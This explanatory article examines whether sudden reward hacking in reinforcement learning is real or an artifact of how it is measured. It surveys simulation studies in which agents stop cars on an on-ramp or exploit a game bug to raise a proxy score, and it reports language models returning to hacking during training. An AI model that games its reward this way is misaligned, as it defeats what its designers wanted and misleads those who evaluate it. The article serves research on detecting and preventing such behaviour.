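# Are sharp transitions in reward hacking real, or artifacts of measurement?

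## What "sharp transition" means, and the two accounts

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a higher score without doing better at the task the score is meant to measure. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system tries many actions and shifts toward those that earned a numerical reward. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they train on a substitute, and training tends to produce behavior that raises the substitute score without serving the goal. Some researchers report that this happens suddenly. As a system grows larger or trains for longer, the outcome its designers wanted holds steady or improves, then collapses, while the training score keeps climbing. Researchers still dispute whether the system itself changes suddenly or the collapse is an artifact of how they measure it, partly because "sharp" can mean several things.

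### Reward hacking in an invented example

Suppose a company trains an agent to run its help desk and gives it one point for every ticket it closes. These points are the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. The company wants problems solved, so it calls the customers afterwards and records the share whose problem has gone away. This share is the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted. They use it to evaluate the agent, not to train it. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose what to do with a ticket. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, which here means handling one ticket from opening to end. The engineers periodically save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, so that they can test later how the agent behaved at that point in training.

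When the agent works a ticket honestly, it closes the ticket only when it has solved the problem, which happens 70 percent of the time. It can also close a ticket unread, which always succeeds but solves nothing. Let p be the share of tickets it closes unread. The proxy reward is 0.7(1 − p) + p, or 0.7 + 0.3p, and the true reward is 0.7(1 − p). Increasing p raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so training pushes p upward. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Closing tickets unread is therefore reward hacking, and p is the hack rate, the share of rollouts that count as hacking.

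Independent evaluations also have errors. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the proxy for language models comes from human annotations, labels from another AI, or programs such as unit tests. They add that hacking in these models rarely looks like total collapse of the task. More often, the output comes to look good to the evaluator while missing the goal.

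Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house whose three rooms matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, then under the proxy, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but under the true reward it scores lower. If the robot earns points for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists and the pair of rewards is unhackable. But they proved that over all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant.

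So hacking is almost always possible, but the definition only compares two policies and assumes nothing about the path training takes from one to the other. Whether hacking appears suddenly is therefore an empirical question, and the theorem is not evidence either way. The paper does include the sentence "Reward hacking can occur suddenly", with a sketch, not based on data, of a true reward that rises and then drops off. But that sentence is part of its review of earlier work and relies on plots by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022).

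A rival definition of reward hacking can create a jump. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a good definition must set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. They take the threshold from a base policy, a reference for ordinary behavior. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking has happened when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. If the base policy is the help desk's human staff, who solved 60 percent of problems, an agent that slips from 61 to 59 percent becomes a reward hacker. The definition is sensible, but a graph that used it as the vertical axis would show a jump in every run that crossed the threshold.

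### Three claims in one word

Pan and colleagues use "phase transition" for a capability level beyond which an agent's behavior changes qualitatively and its true reward drops steeply, and they warn that earlier results give little sign of the change. This combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: the score changes quickly, the behavior changes in kind, and the change could not have been predicted. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) combines them in much the same way, defining a phase transition as a dramatic change in overall behavior that smaller systems would not have revealed.

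An abrupt fall in true reward can be real even when no new behavior lies behind it. Suppose the help-desk agent's replies shrink by a few words every thousand training steps, and the instruction that fixes most customers' problems comes at the end of the reply. The true reward holds for a long time, then falls quickly once the replies become too short to include that instruction. The loss to customers is real, even though the agent is still doing the same sort of thing, only more briefly, and anyone tracking reply length could have predicted the timing of the fall well in advance.

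If the share of tickets closed unread rises by one percentage point every thousand steps, the true reward falls in a straight line that is easy to extrapolate. The agent's behavior has still changed in kind, because closing a ticket unread is a different activity from answering it. A change in kind can even leave the true reward unchanged. Wahi reports on a production system in which a revised prompt used vocabulary that an AI judge favored. One of the judge's pass rates rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

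Forecasts can also fail on a smooth curve. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to keep a system's failures under control as a sum of power laws in model size, one for each type of failure. The sum is smooth, but its steepest term contributes little at small sizes and dominates at large ones, so the slope keeps rising and a fit to small models underestimates the effort needed for larger ones. In one run of Canale's toy model, a fit to the visible sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, while the fastest-growing failure that gets corrected has an exponent of 1.15. Effort grows more slowly than model size when the exponent is below 1 and faster when it is above 1, so the fit wrongly predicts that effort will grow more slowly than the model. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Conversely, the freezing of water is an abrupt change in kind, but anyone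 with a thermometer can predict it.

### The two accounts

One account, the change-in-kind account, holds that the policy itself changes. Below some level of capability or training, the agent cannot carry out the exploit or has not found it, so it raises its score by doing the task. Above that level, it uses the exploit, and the proxy and true rewards diverge. The best evidence for this account comes from watching rollouts rather than reading curves, because rollouts can reveal that the agent has a new strategy. The account is also plausible because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short of the best available, so better optimization can produce a new type of behavior. They cite a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

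Under the measurement account, the underlying quantity changes gradually, but the way it is measured or reported makes the change look sudden. This has three common causes.

A threshold metric, such as pass or fail, changes only when an underlying quantity crosses a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) formalizes this with a latent score s(C) that improves smoothly with compute C and a benchmark score that is 1 if s(C) is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score jumps when s crosses τ, however slowly s is rising. In Zhao's example, a model's probability for the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question, but its accuracy stays at zero because one wrong answer remains slightly more likely. A continuous metric, which registers small changes in the underlying quantity, would have recorded the whole climb.

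Widely spaced measurements can also make a gradual change look sharp, even without a cutoff. Suppose the help desk's hack rate at seven checkpoints, a thousand steps apart, is 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. An engineer who saved only the first and last checkpoints would see a jump from 5 to 95 percent. Model sizes can be just as widely spaced, and each added size requires a new training run.

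Nonlinear scoring is the remaining way that measurement could make a gradual change look sharp. Suppose each customer sends ten tickets and counts as satisfied only if the agent solves all ten. If the chance of solving a ticket gradually falls from 99 to 80 percent, and the tickets are independent, the share of satisfied customers falls from 90 to 11 percent (0.99 and 0.80, each to the tenth power). Sometimes, though, the score measures what people care about. If customers really do leave after one failure, the company loses most of them, and the measurement account explains why the drop is so steep but doesn't make it an artifact.

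Researchers have had the same argument for years about the abilities of language models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported sudden gains with scale, and Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric might have produced them.

Both accounts can be partly right about the same run. In the seven hack rates above, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the hack rate, rise by exactly one from each checkpoint to the next, so they plot as a straight line. Plotted as percentages, the same rates form an S-curve that rises slowly at the ends and quickly in the middle, where the agent goes from mostly answering tickets to mostly discarding them. That change is real and fast, but continuous. The useful questions are how fast it is, against which control variable (the quantity on the horizontal axis), and what the rollouts contain on either side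 of it.

Grokking, a better-studied case, also combines gradual growth with a change in kind. A small network fits its training examples early, fails on unseen ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes analysis of such networks showing that the circuit that computes the general rule grows gradually during the long plateau. The sharp improvement comes when that circuit is complete and the network sheds the parts that had memorized examples. Zhao also writes that a new internal mechanism and a threshold effect are not mutually exclusive explanations, and that one cannot distinguish them by plotting accuracy against scale.

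### Phase transitions in physics and in machine learning

Physicists define a phase transition as a singularity, so a rapid change alone does not qualify. At a singularity, the free energy per particle, whose derivatives give the other thermal properties, stops being a smooth function of temperature. The transition is first-order if the first derivative is discontinuous there, and second-order if only the second derivative is. In a finite system, the free energy is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, which is smooth everywhere. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) therefore states that phase transitions "cannot occur in any finite system".

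A simple model shows where the break comes from. A system of N parts sits in one of two states, and the energy gap between them is proportional to N. The chance of finding it in the high-temperature state is 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)), where x measures how far the control variable has moved past the balance point. The chance rises from 10 to 90 percent as x increases by 0.44 with ten parts, or by 0.0044 with a thousand. The curve is smooth for every finite N and becomes a true step only as N approaches infinity.

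Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, gives the example of a bucket of water left out on a winter day, which is also finite. With about 10^25 molecules, its thermal quantities remain smooth, but near the freezing point they change so steeply that the change is a discontinuity for practical purposes. Physicists study the infinite limit because it picks out such points. They call a change that is merely rapid a "cross-over", and *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) cautions that not everything computer scientists and engineers call a phase transition is one.

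Some machine-learning theory keeps to the strict sense. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), on how components that copy earlier text emerge in a network as training data grows, defines its transitions in a large-system limit and notes that they soften at finite size. Most experiments study a handful of networks of fixed size, with no such limit to take, and use the term in its everyday sense. Zhao calls this an operational use and says it should come with an order parameter, a statistic that is small in one regime and large in the other, and preferably not the metric whose jump needs explaining. In the reward-hacking literature, "phase transition" usually just means a threshold at which behavior changes in kind and true reward falls sharply. It is correct to object that this is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense, but the objection is of little use because no finite system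 meets that definition.

### What hangs on the answer

Which account is right matters for early warning, because developers want to use small models and early checkpoints to predict how a large model will behave at the end of training. If the measurement account is right, the early data often already contain the warning, and a finer metric would reveal it. For example, a yes-or-no score would hide a rise in the hack rate from 5 to 12 percent. If the change-in-kind account is right, the early data describe an agent that is doing something different from what the later one will do. For that reason, Pan and colleagues concluded from their simulations of traffic and other systems that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

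However, the link between the two accounts and forecasting is looser than this suggests. The gradual growth inside grokking networks is of limited help to a forecaster, because researchers typically work out what to measure from the finished circuit and only then go back to earlier checkpoints. A hack rate that is visible from the start may also be a poor guide to timing. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict hacking before a training run begins, defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the rollouts hack. Policies that began with a higher hack rate sometimes took substantially longer to reach that point. Changing the learning rate, number of rollouts or order of training prompts also markedly altered the course of hacking, even when the starting policy was the same.

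Forecasting is even harder when the early rate appears to be zero. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Qwen language models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started at zero on a measure of harmful exploitation, then diverged substantially during training. The researchers also drew 100 samples from each model before training and concluded that rollouts alone do not reveal which models are susceptible. This limits early testing as developers practice it, but it does not show that the behavior was absent. If a model misbehaves once in 200 attempts, a batch of 100 will contain no instance about 60 percent of the time, yet reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that is only occasionally sampled and rewarded.

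## Traffic, epidemic, Atari and insulin simulations: the 2022 claim

The claim that true reward can collapse once an agent becomes capable enough comes mainly from simulations that Pan and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2022. Researchers had already reported many cases of reward hacking, several in video games, but had done little systematic work on when it arises. Pan and colleagues trained agents of differing capability on the same flawed rewards, then compared the agents' proxy and true rewards.

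### Four simulations and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with cars that follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as possible but brakes when the car ahead gets close. The policy sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars, given their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly in front of and behind them. One road has an on-ramp where cars merge onto a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

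The epidemic simulation models COVID-19 in a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules on a five-stage scale. The Atari game is Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. In the insulin simulation, the policy doses a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

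Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, each deliberately flawed. Some give a consideration too little weight, some substitute one quantity for another, and some leave something out.

| Simulation | What the designers want | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Marked as a transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Underpenalizes acceleration | No | No |
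| Traffic | Same | Underpenalizes lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Underpenalizes health cost | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Points, with smooth movement | Gives movement too little weight | No | No |
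| Atari | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and Pan and colleagues marked four of those five as phase transitions. Three of these four come from the traffic simulator and one from the epidemic simulator, so the evidence for sudden collapse covers only two of the four kinds of task. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the proxy gave a consideration too little weight, but in four of the five cases where the proxy had a different flaw. In most cases the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, so the proxies were plausible choices.

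Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the width and depth of the neural networks, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation. They always made the actor network, which chooses actions, the same size as the critic network, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. A larger agent therefore had both a more flexible policy and a better critic, and the results cannot separate their effects.

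They also tested three other kinds of capability. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, but then the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell. That proxy penalized jerky movement too little, much like the Atari proxy that did no harm as networks grew, so whether a flaw does damage can depend on which kind of capability increases. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the policy's acceleration commands to multiples of a fixed step. A finer step lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the policy better information. The true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy reward.

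These checks support the general trend that more capable agents often serve their designers worse. They provide little evidence about whether the change is sudden, because the four transitions in the table all come from varying network size.

### Stopping on the on-ramp

The clearest of the four transitions occurs at the highway merge, where the designers want a short average commute but the proxy rewards high average velocity. The two rewards are otherwise very similar. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which both also include terms for acceleration and the gap between cars, with identical weights.

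Smaller policies merge the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slows other traffic slightly. Larger policies stop the self-driving cars so they never merge. Highway traffic then flows freely, and average velocity rises because there are far more cars on the highway than on the ramp. The average commute gets much worse, because the passengers in the stopped cars never arrive.

An example with invented numbers shows how average velocity can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometer to travel, 19 on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the highway cars do 25 meters per second and the ramp car does 15. Average velocity is 24.5 meters per second, and the average trip takes 41 seconds. If the ramp car stops instead, the highway cars speed up to 28 meters per second and finish in 36 seconds. Average velocity rises to 26.6 meters per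 second, even with the ramp car at zero. But once the ramp car has waited five minutes, the average trip, counting its wait so far, is 49 seconds, and after ten minutes it is 64. The stopped car can lower average velocity only by a limited amount, because its speed can't go below zero, but the longer it waits, the more it adds to the average commute, without limit. Laidlaw and colleagues, who later used the same simulation, add that the stopped car blocks the cars behind it on the ramp, so their commutes grow too.

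Cui, Macke and colleagues had already run into this weakness of average velocity in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021). They trained policies on a merge in the same traffic simulator, with the self-driving cars on the highway and only human drivers on the ramp. Rewarding average velocity raised it from 7.3 meters per second under human driving to 19.3, but the number of vehicles leaving the road fell from 1,558 an hour to 1,379. Their explanation is that a policy can hold back traffic at the entrance, and vehicles that have not yet entered the simulated road don't count toward the average. When they rewarded the number of vehicles leaving instead, it rose to 1,804 an hour.

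So the exploit is not specific to the 2022 code. Cui and colleagues did not vary network size, and they reported the best of three training runs, so their results can't show how suddenly the exploit appears as networks grow. They do show that it comes in degrees, since their policy still let through 89 percent as many vehicles as human drivers did. In principle, the amount by which a policy holds up traffic could therefore change gradually with network size.

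It is also unclear why a larger network should be necessary. A tiny network can output "brake" in every situation, although it takes more capacity to stop the cars on the ramp while driving others normally. The larger networks may have differed from the smaller ones mainly in which strategies their training found, rather than in which they could represent. If so, two networks of the same size could end up with different strategies by chance.

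### Early lockdowns, costly insulin and a stalled plane

In the epidemic simulation, the proxy includes harm to health and the economy but omits political damage. The larger policy tightens social distancing earlier than the smaller one. This scores well on the proxy because it keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward also penalizes political damage, on the reasoning that strict rules without visible signs of infection may provoke public unrest.

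Pan and colleagues count this as a qualitative shift, but the case is weaker than for the traffic merge. A government that locks down before an outbreak is visible is arguably behaving differently from one that reacts to full hospitals, but "earlier" is a matter of degree, and they illustrate the shift with just one larger policy and one smaller one. A natural check would be to plot, for each network size, intensive-care use on the day the strictest rules begin. If it fell steadily as networks grew, the policies would be changing gradually, regardless of how the true reward changed.

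The weight designers give to political cost also affects the depth of the fall, but it can't make a gradual change sudden. In the version Liu and colleagues use, political cost has a weight of 10, the same as infections, while the level of restrictions has a weight of 0.1. The proxy therefore leaves out one of the two most heavily weighted terms.

The insulin case shows that reward hacking can develop without a transition. The proxy rewards a low risk of dangerous glucose levels, while the true reward reflects the priorities of a patient with little money, who may prefer the treatment with the lowest expected cost. An agent trained on the proxy has no incentive to limit cost, and larger networks did worse on the true reward, but Pan and colleagues saw no sudden shift. Calling this reward hacking is a little awkward, since the agent is looking after the patient's health, and later users of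 the simulation swapped the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health the true reward.

In Riverraid, some agents behaved in a qualitatively different way, with no clear link to network size. In one version, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting little, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the two rewards agreed. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing. Anyone looking only at the average trend with size would have concluded that this proxy was safe.

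### Could the measurements have produced the drops?

The objection that a threshold metric creates the jump is weak here, because the true rewards sum quantities such as commute time and acceleration over a whole rollout, and none of them is a pass-or-fail score. A car either merges or doesn't, but that threshold is part of the simulated traffic rather than the metric.

Nonlinear scoring is a more serious possibility, because commute time depends on the reciprocal of speed. A car takes 67 seconds to cover a kilometer at 15 meters per second, 200 seconds at 5 meters per second, and 1,000 seconds at 1 meter per second. If each larger network had made the ramp car drive a little more slowly, the true reward would have fallen gradually at first and then sharply, with no change of strategy. Two observations count against this explanation. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward, average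 velocity, also rises rapidly at the transitions. Average velocity does not depend on a reciprocal, so a steady slowdown of the ramp car should have raised it steadily. Pan and colleagues also describe the cars under the larger policies as stopped, not crawling.

Sampling is the bigger problem, because the plots can't show what happens between neighboring network sizes. If ten networks are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude in parameter count, each has about 2.2 times as many parameters as the next smallest. With five networks, the factor is 5.6. A change that looks vertical on such a plot could therefore extend over a doubling in size or more.

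Training a separate network at each size can also make a gradual change look sudden by chance. Suppose the probability that a training run ends in the exploit rises across five sizes, from 10 percent to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A researcher who trains one network at each size sees only whether that network stops the cars. About 57 percent of the time, the results will show a single clean jump, with every network below some size merging and every network above it stopping. The researcher would reasonably mark a transition there, even though nothing special happens at that size. Ten or twenty seeds at each size would make the gradual rise clear.

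Pan and colleagues don't give the number of seeds per network size in their evaluation protocol. They introduce the dashed red lines on their plots as marking sudden drops in true reward, without a numerical criterion or statistical test, so they appear to have placed the lines by eye. This is a reasonable way to point out a feature of a graph, but it is weak support for the claim of a critical threshold in network size.

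None of this undermines the change in behavior itself. In the invented example, every network either merges or stops, which are distinct behaviors, even though the probability of each changes gradually with size. The rollouts at the merge are good evidence that small and large policies follow different strategies, but much weaker evidence that the switch happens at a particular size.

Polynomaly, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues released with the paper to encourage work on detecting reward hacking, can't show whether the transitions are sharp. It covers the traffic and epidemic simulations. A detector receives a trusted policy with moderate performance and must decide whether another policy is aberrant. One author labeled the policies, and the benchmark excludes those the author found ambiguous, so an analysis would find two separate groups whether or not there was a continuum between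 them. The estimates behind the labels also varied in quality, because they averaged the true reward over as few as 5 rollouts for some policies and as many as 32 for others. The standard error of the average is 45 percent of the standard deviation between individual rollouts with 5 rollouts, and 18 percent with 32.

### Later experiments with the same simulations

Several groups have since used these simulations to test ways of preventing reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues provide the most informative results for this question, and they confirmed that the exploits are robust. Over five seeds, policies trained on the traffic proxy reached a median true reward of −57.4 (in thousands), against −2.3 for a policy that imitates human driving. The epidemic and insulin policies also did far worse than their reference policies. But they used one network size for each simulation and chose training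 settings partly to make sure that hacking would occur, so they reproduced the hacking without testing whether it begins with a sharp transition.

They did vary the strength of their remedy, a penalty subtracted from the proxy reward when a policy strays from the reference policy. They trained policies at many penalty strengths, with five seeds at each. This gives a finely spaced sweep over a different control variable, since a weaker penalty leaves the agent freer to exploit the proxy.

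In the traffic simulation, the median true reward jumps from −53.4 to −1.25 when the strength of one form of the penalty rises from 0.00005 to 0.0001. With another form, it jumps from −54.4 at 0.00001 to −1.35 at 0.00002. At 0.00002, the standard deviation across the five seeds is 30.3, compared with 2.8 at the setting below and 0.06 at the setting above. Laidlaw and colleagues don't list results for individual seeds, but three runs near −1.35 and two near −57 would give almost exactly that spread. The same settings appear to have led some runs to merge and others to stop, depending only on the random seed.

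In the insulin simulation, by contrast, the median true reward rises gradually. As the first form of the penalty increases from 0.00015 to 0.006, in steps of 2 or 2.5 times, the median goes from −577 to −498, −364, −182, −101 and −62. Results vary little between seeds, with standard deviations between 5 and 12 at each step. Similar methods, with comparable spacing and the same number of seeds, therefore produced a jump in one simulation and a gradual rise in the other, which is hard to explain as an artifact of sampling. The contrast also matches the 2022 results, even though Laidlaw and colleagues had reversed the insulin rewards. In 2022, the merge had a transition and insulin did not.

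Some results are less clear. With a third form of the penalty, one traffic setting has a median of −42.2, well short of full collapse, with a standard deviation of 22. In the epidemic simulation, one doubling of the penalty improves the median from −34.2 to −12.5, close to the reference policy's −12.3. But the hacking policies' scores vary so much between seeds and settings that the policies under weaker penalties are hard to describe as a single strategy.

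These results show that the merge simulation has two very different outcomes and that a small change in incentives can switch training from one to the other. They can't show that network size does the same, because a penalty changes which policy is best under the training objective, whereas a larger network changes which policies the agent can represent and find, which could happen more gradually.

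The later studies that reused these simulations do not locate the 2022 transitions any more precisely than the original plots do, because none of them repeated the sweep over network size. Liu and colleagues trained policies with five seeds, but to compare defenses. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used three seeds to test a method that corrects a flawed reward using people's preferences between pairs of rollouts. Some of the rival methods improved and then got worse again as they received more preferences, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to small changes in a reward function causing large changes in performance. That fits the jump in the traffic results, although here the reward function varied rather than the network size.

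Pan and colleagues' conclusion that extrapolating trends is not enough holds for a developer who follows one average curve, even if the exact shape of the drop is uncertain. A developer who trained several seeds at each size might have had some warning, because the exploit could appear in a few runs while the typical run still looked fine. Something like this seems to have happened at the traffic setting where the seeds split. The median policy there had a better true reward than the imitation of human driving (−1.35 against −2.28), while probably two of the five runs had already collapsed.

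## How the best policy can switch abruptly: a two-policy model and a gridworld

In the merge simulation, doubling a small penalty switched most training runs from one outcome to the other. Optimization theory explains how a small change in incentives can do this even when all the underlying quantities change smoothly. This explanation is the best theoretical argument that some sharp transitions are real.

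### A smooth payoff and a sudden switch

Suppose an agent can choose between two policies and always picks the one with the higher proxy reward. The honest policy earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The exploit earns a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of X, which rises smoothly with capability because a more capable agent carries out the exploit better. The agent picks the honest policy when X is below 1 and the exploit when X is above 1. Its true reward falls from 1 to 0 between X = 0.999 and X = 1.001, although neither policy has changed noticeably and nobody has applied a cutoff to the score.

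The agent's proxy reward is the larger of 1 and X, so it stays flat until the switch and then begins to climb, without a jump. A developer watching only the training score would see nothing dramatic when the true reward collapsed.

The true reward also can't be used to predict the switch, because it stays at exactly 1 until the switch happens. X can, because anyone who knew about the exploit could script it, score it at several levels of capability, and estimate when it would start to earn more reward than honest behavior.

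The switch depends on how much reward the exploit earns relative to honest work, so making honest work less rewarding should bring hacking on sooner. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports something similar in two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved tasks legitimately for a while and then went back to hacking. The researchers capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each training update, at values between 10 and 50. In both models, a tighter cap brought hacking back sooner. On easier tasks, which offered more honest reward, Phi never went back to hacking, but Llama still did. The cap reduces the influence of honest solutions on training but leaves their reward unchanged, so its effect parallels the two-policy model but doesn't test it directly.

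### Randomness gives the switch a width

Most trained agents act partly at random. A standard way to model this is to choose each policy with probability proportional to e^(reward/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of randomness. The probability of the exploit is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(X − 1)/T)).

The average true reward is 1 − p. Solving for X shows that p rises from 10 to 90 percent as X increases by 2T log 9, or about 4.4T. This increase is 0.044 when T is 0.01 and 0.88 when T is 0.2.

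| X | Exploit rate, strict maximizer | Exploit rate, T = 0.01 | Exploit rate, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | Almost 0% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0.7% | 44% |
| 1.00 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 100% | 99.3% | 56% |
| 1.20 | 100% | Almost 100% | 73% |

Sharpness is therefore a real property of the agent, and it is a matter of degree. The log-odds of the exploit rise in a straight line, like those of the help desk's hack rates, and the line is 20 times steeper at the lower temperature.

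How sharp the change looks in an experiment also depends on how quickly X responds to the control variable. If X rises by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in network size, the cooler agent goes from 10 to 90 percent as the network grows 2.75 times larger. In an experiment whose networks differ in size by a factor of five, that change could easily look like a single jump. For the warmer agent, the same change would require the network to grow by almost nine orders of magnitude.

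A gradual change isn't necessarily safer. At X = 0.8, the honest policy still has the higher reward, but the warmer agent already uses the exploit 27 percent of the time. Its developers get an earlier warning because the harm starts earlier.

"Threshold" can also mean the peak of a smooth curve rather than an abrupt switch. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. Our model has such a point if we add a useless policy that earns 0 on both rewards and fix X at 1.1. As T falls, the average true reward first rises from 0.33 to about 0.42, because the agent stops choosing the useless policy, and then declines toward 0.

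### When a small change in reward moves the optimal policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes agents that make many decisions in a row. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts optimally, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. Changing the reward function by at most ε changes every Q* value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so Q* changes continuously with the reward. But an optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q*, and its behavior can jump when a small change in these values alters which action ranks highest.

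If each situation has a single best action, and still does under all nearby reward functions, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. When the set of actions is finite, like a language model's vocabulary, the policy doesn't change at all. By the bound on Q*, an action whose value exceeds the next-best action's by δ remains the best as long as the reward changes by less than δ(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this limit is only 0.0005.

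When actions tie for best, there is no margin. In the proof, Xu raises the Q* value of one tied action by a small amount ε and derives a reward function that produces the new values. That function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), yet the raised action is now the only best one. An arbitrarily small change in reward can therefore move the optimal policy from one action to another. Choosing evenly among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because with m tied actions, a share (m − 1)/m of the probability still moves to the raised action, which is half when there are two.

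Xu argues that ties are common when language models train on pass-or-fail rewards, because many different answers get the same score. In the two-policy model, the only tie is at X = 1, but a steadily improving exploit has to pass through it. Both policies earn the same proxy reward at the tie, so the agent loses none by switching. The true reward can still jump, because the continuity result covers only the reward that the agent optimizes.

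Entropy regularization makes the optimal policy continuous. It gives the agent a bonus of α times the entropy of its choices, which is a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions. The optimal policy then takes the same form as the random agent above, with α in place of T. Xu proves that if the reward changes by at most ε, the share of probability that moves in any situation is at most

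ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

For a single decision (γ = 0) with α = 0.01, changing the reward by 0.001 shifts at most 5 percent of the probability. With γ = 0.99 and the same α, a reward change of only 0.0002 raises this bound to 100 percent, so it no longer rules out a complete change of policy. Entropy regularization removes the mathematical discontinuity, but with a small α the policy can still change too steeply for any practical experiment to distinguish the change from a jump. Xu also notes the drawback that the agent must sometimes choose actions it rates as worse.

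Developers of language models more often penalize departures from the starting model, which Xu also discusses. In the two-policy model, a penalty of strength β on the usual measure of departure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) gives a transition 4.4β wide, centered on

X = 1 + β log((1 − p₀)/p₀),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of using the exploit. If β is 0.05 and the starting model uses the exploit once in a thousand attempts, the center is at X = 1.35. The rarer the exploit is at first, the more it has to pay before the agent adopts it.

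### From optimal policies to trained ones

Xu acknowledges that these theorems describe true optima, while real training approaches them through many noisy updates. The difference matters most when two policies are nearly tied, where the incentive to switch is weakest.

In the two-policy model, suppose training adjusts only the agent's log-odds of using the exploit, and each update follows the gradient of the average proxy reward, with no entropy bonus. The log-odds then grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(X − 1), where p is the probability of using the exploit and X is the exploit's proxy reward relative to that of the honest policy. An exploit that yields 1 percent more reward than the honest policy takes ten times as long to become common as one that yields 10 percent more.

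Suppose a training run starts with a hack rate of 1 percent and lasts just long enough to reach 50 percent when X is 1.1. A run of the same length ends at a hack rate of 2 percent when X is 1.05, 10 percent when it is 1.088, and 90 percent when it is 1.112. The optimal policy switches abruptly at X = 1, but the trained policy switches around X = 1.1, with its hack rate rising from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about 0.025.

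Training can also delay the switch because it can't reinforce an exploit that the agent never tries. If the agent discovers the exploit only when X is already well above 1, the proxy reward jumps up as the true reward drops. The rapid rise in the proxy at the highway merge fits this pattern better than it fits an optimizer that switches policies at the tie.

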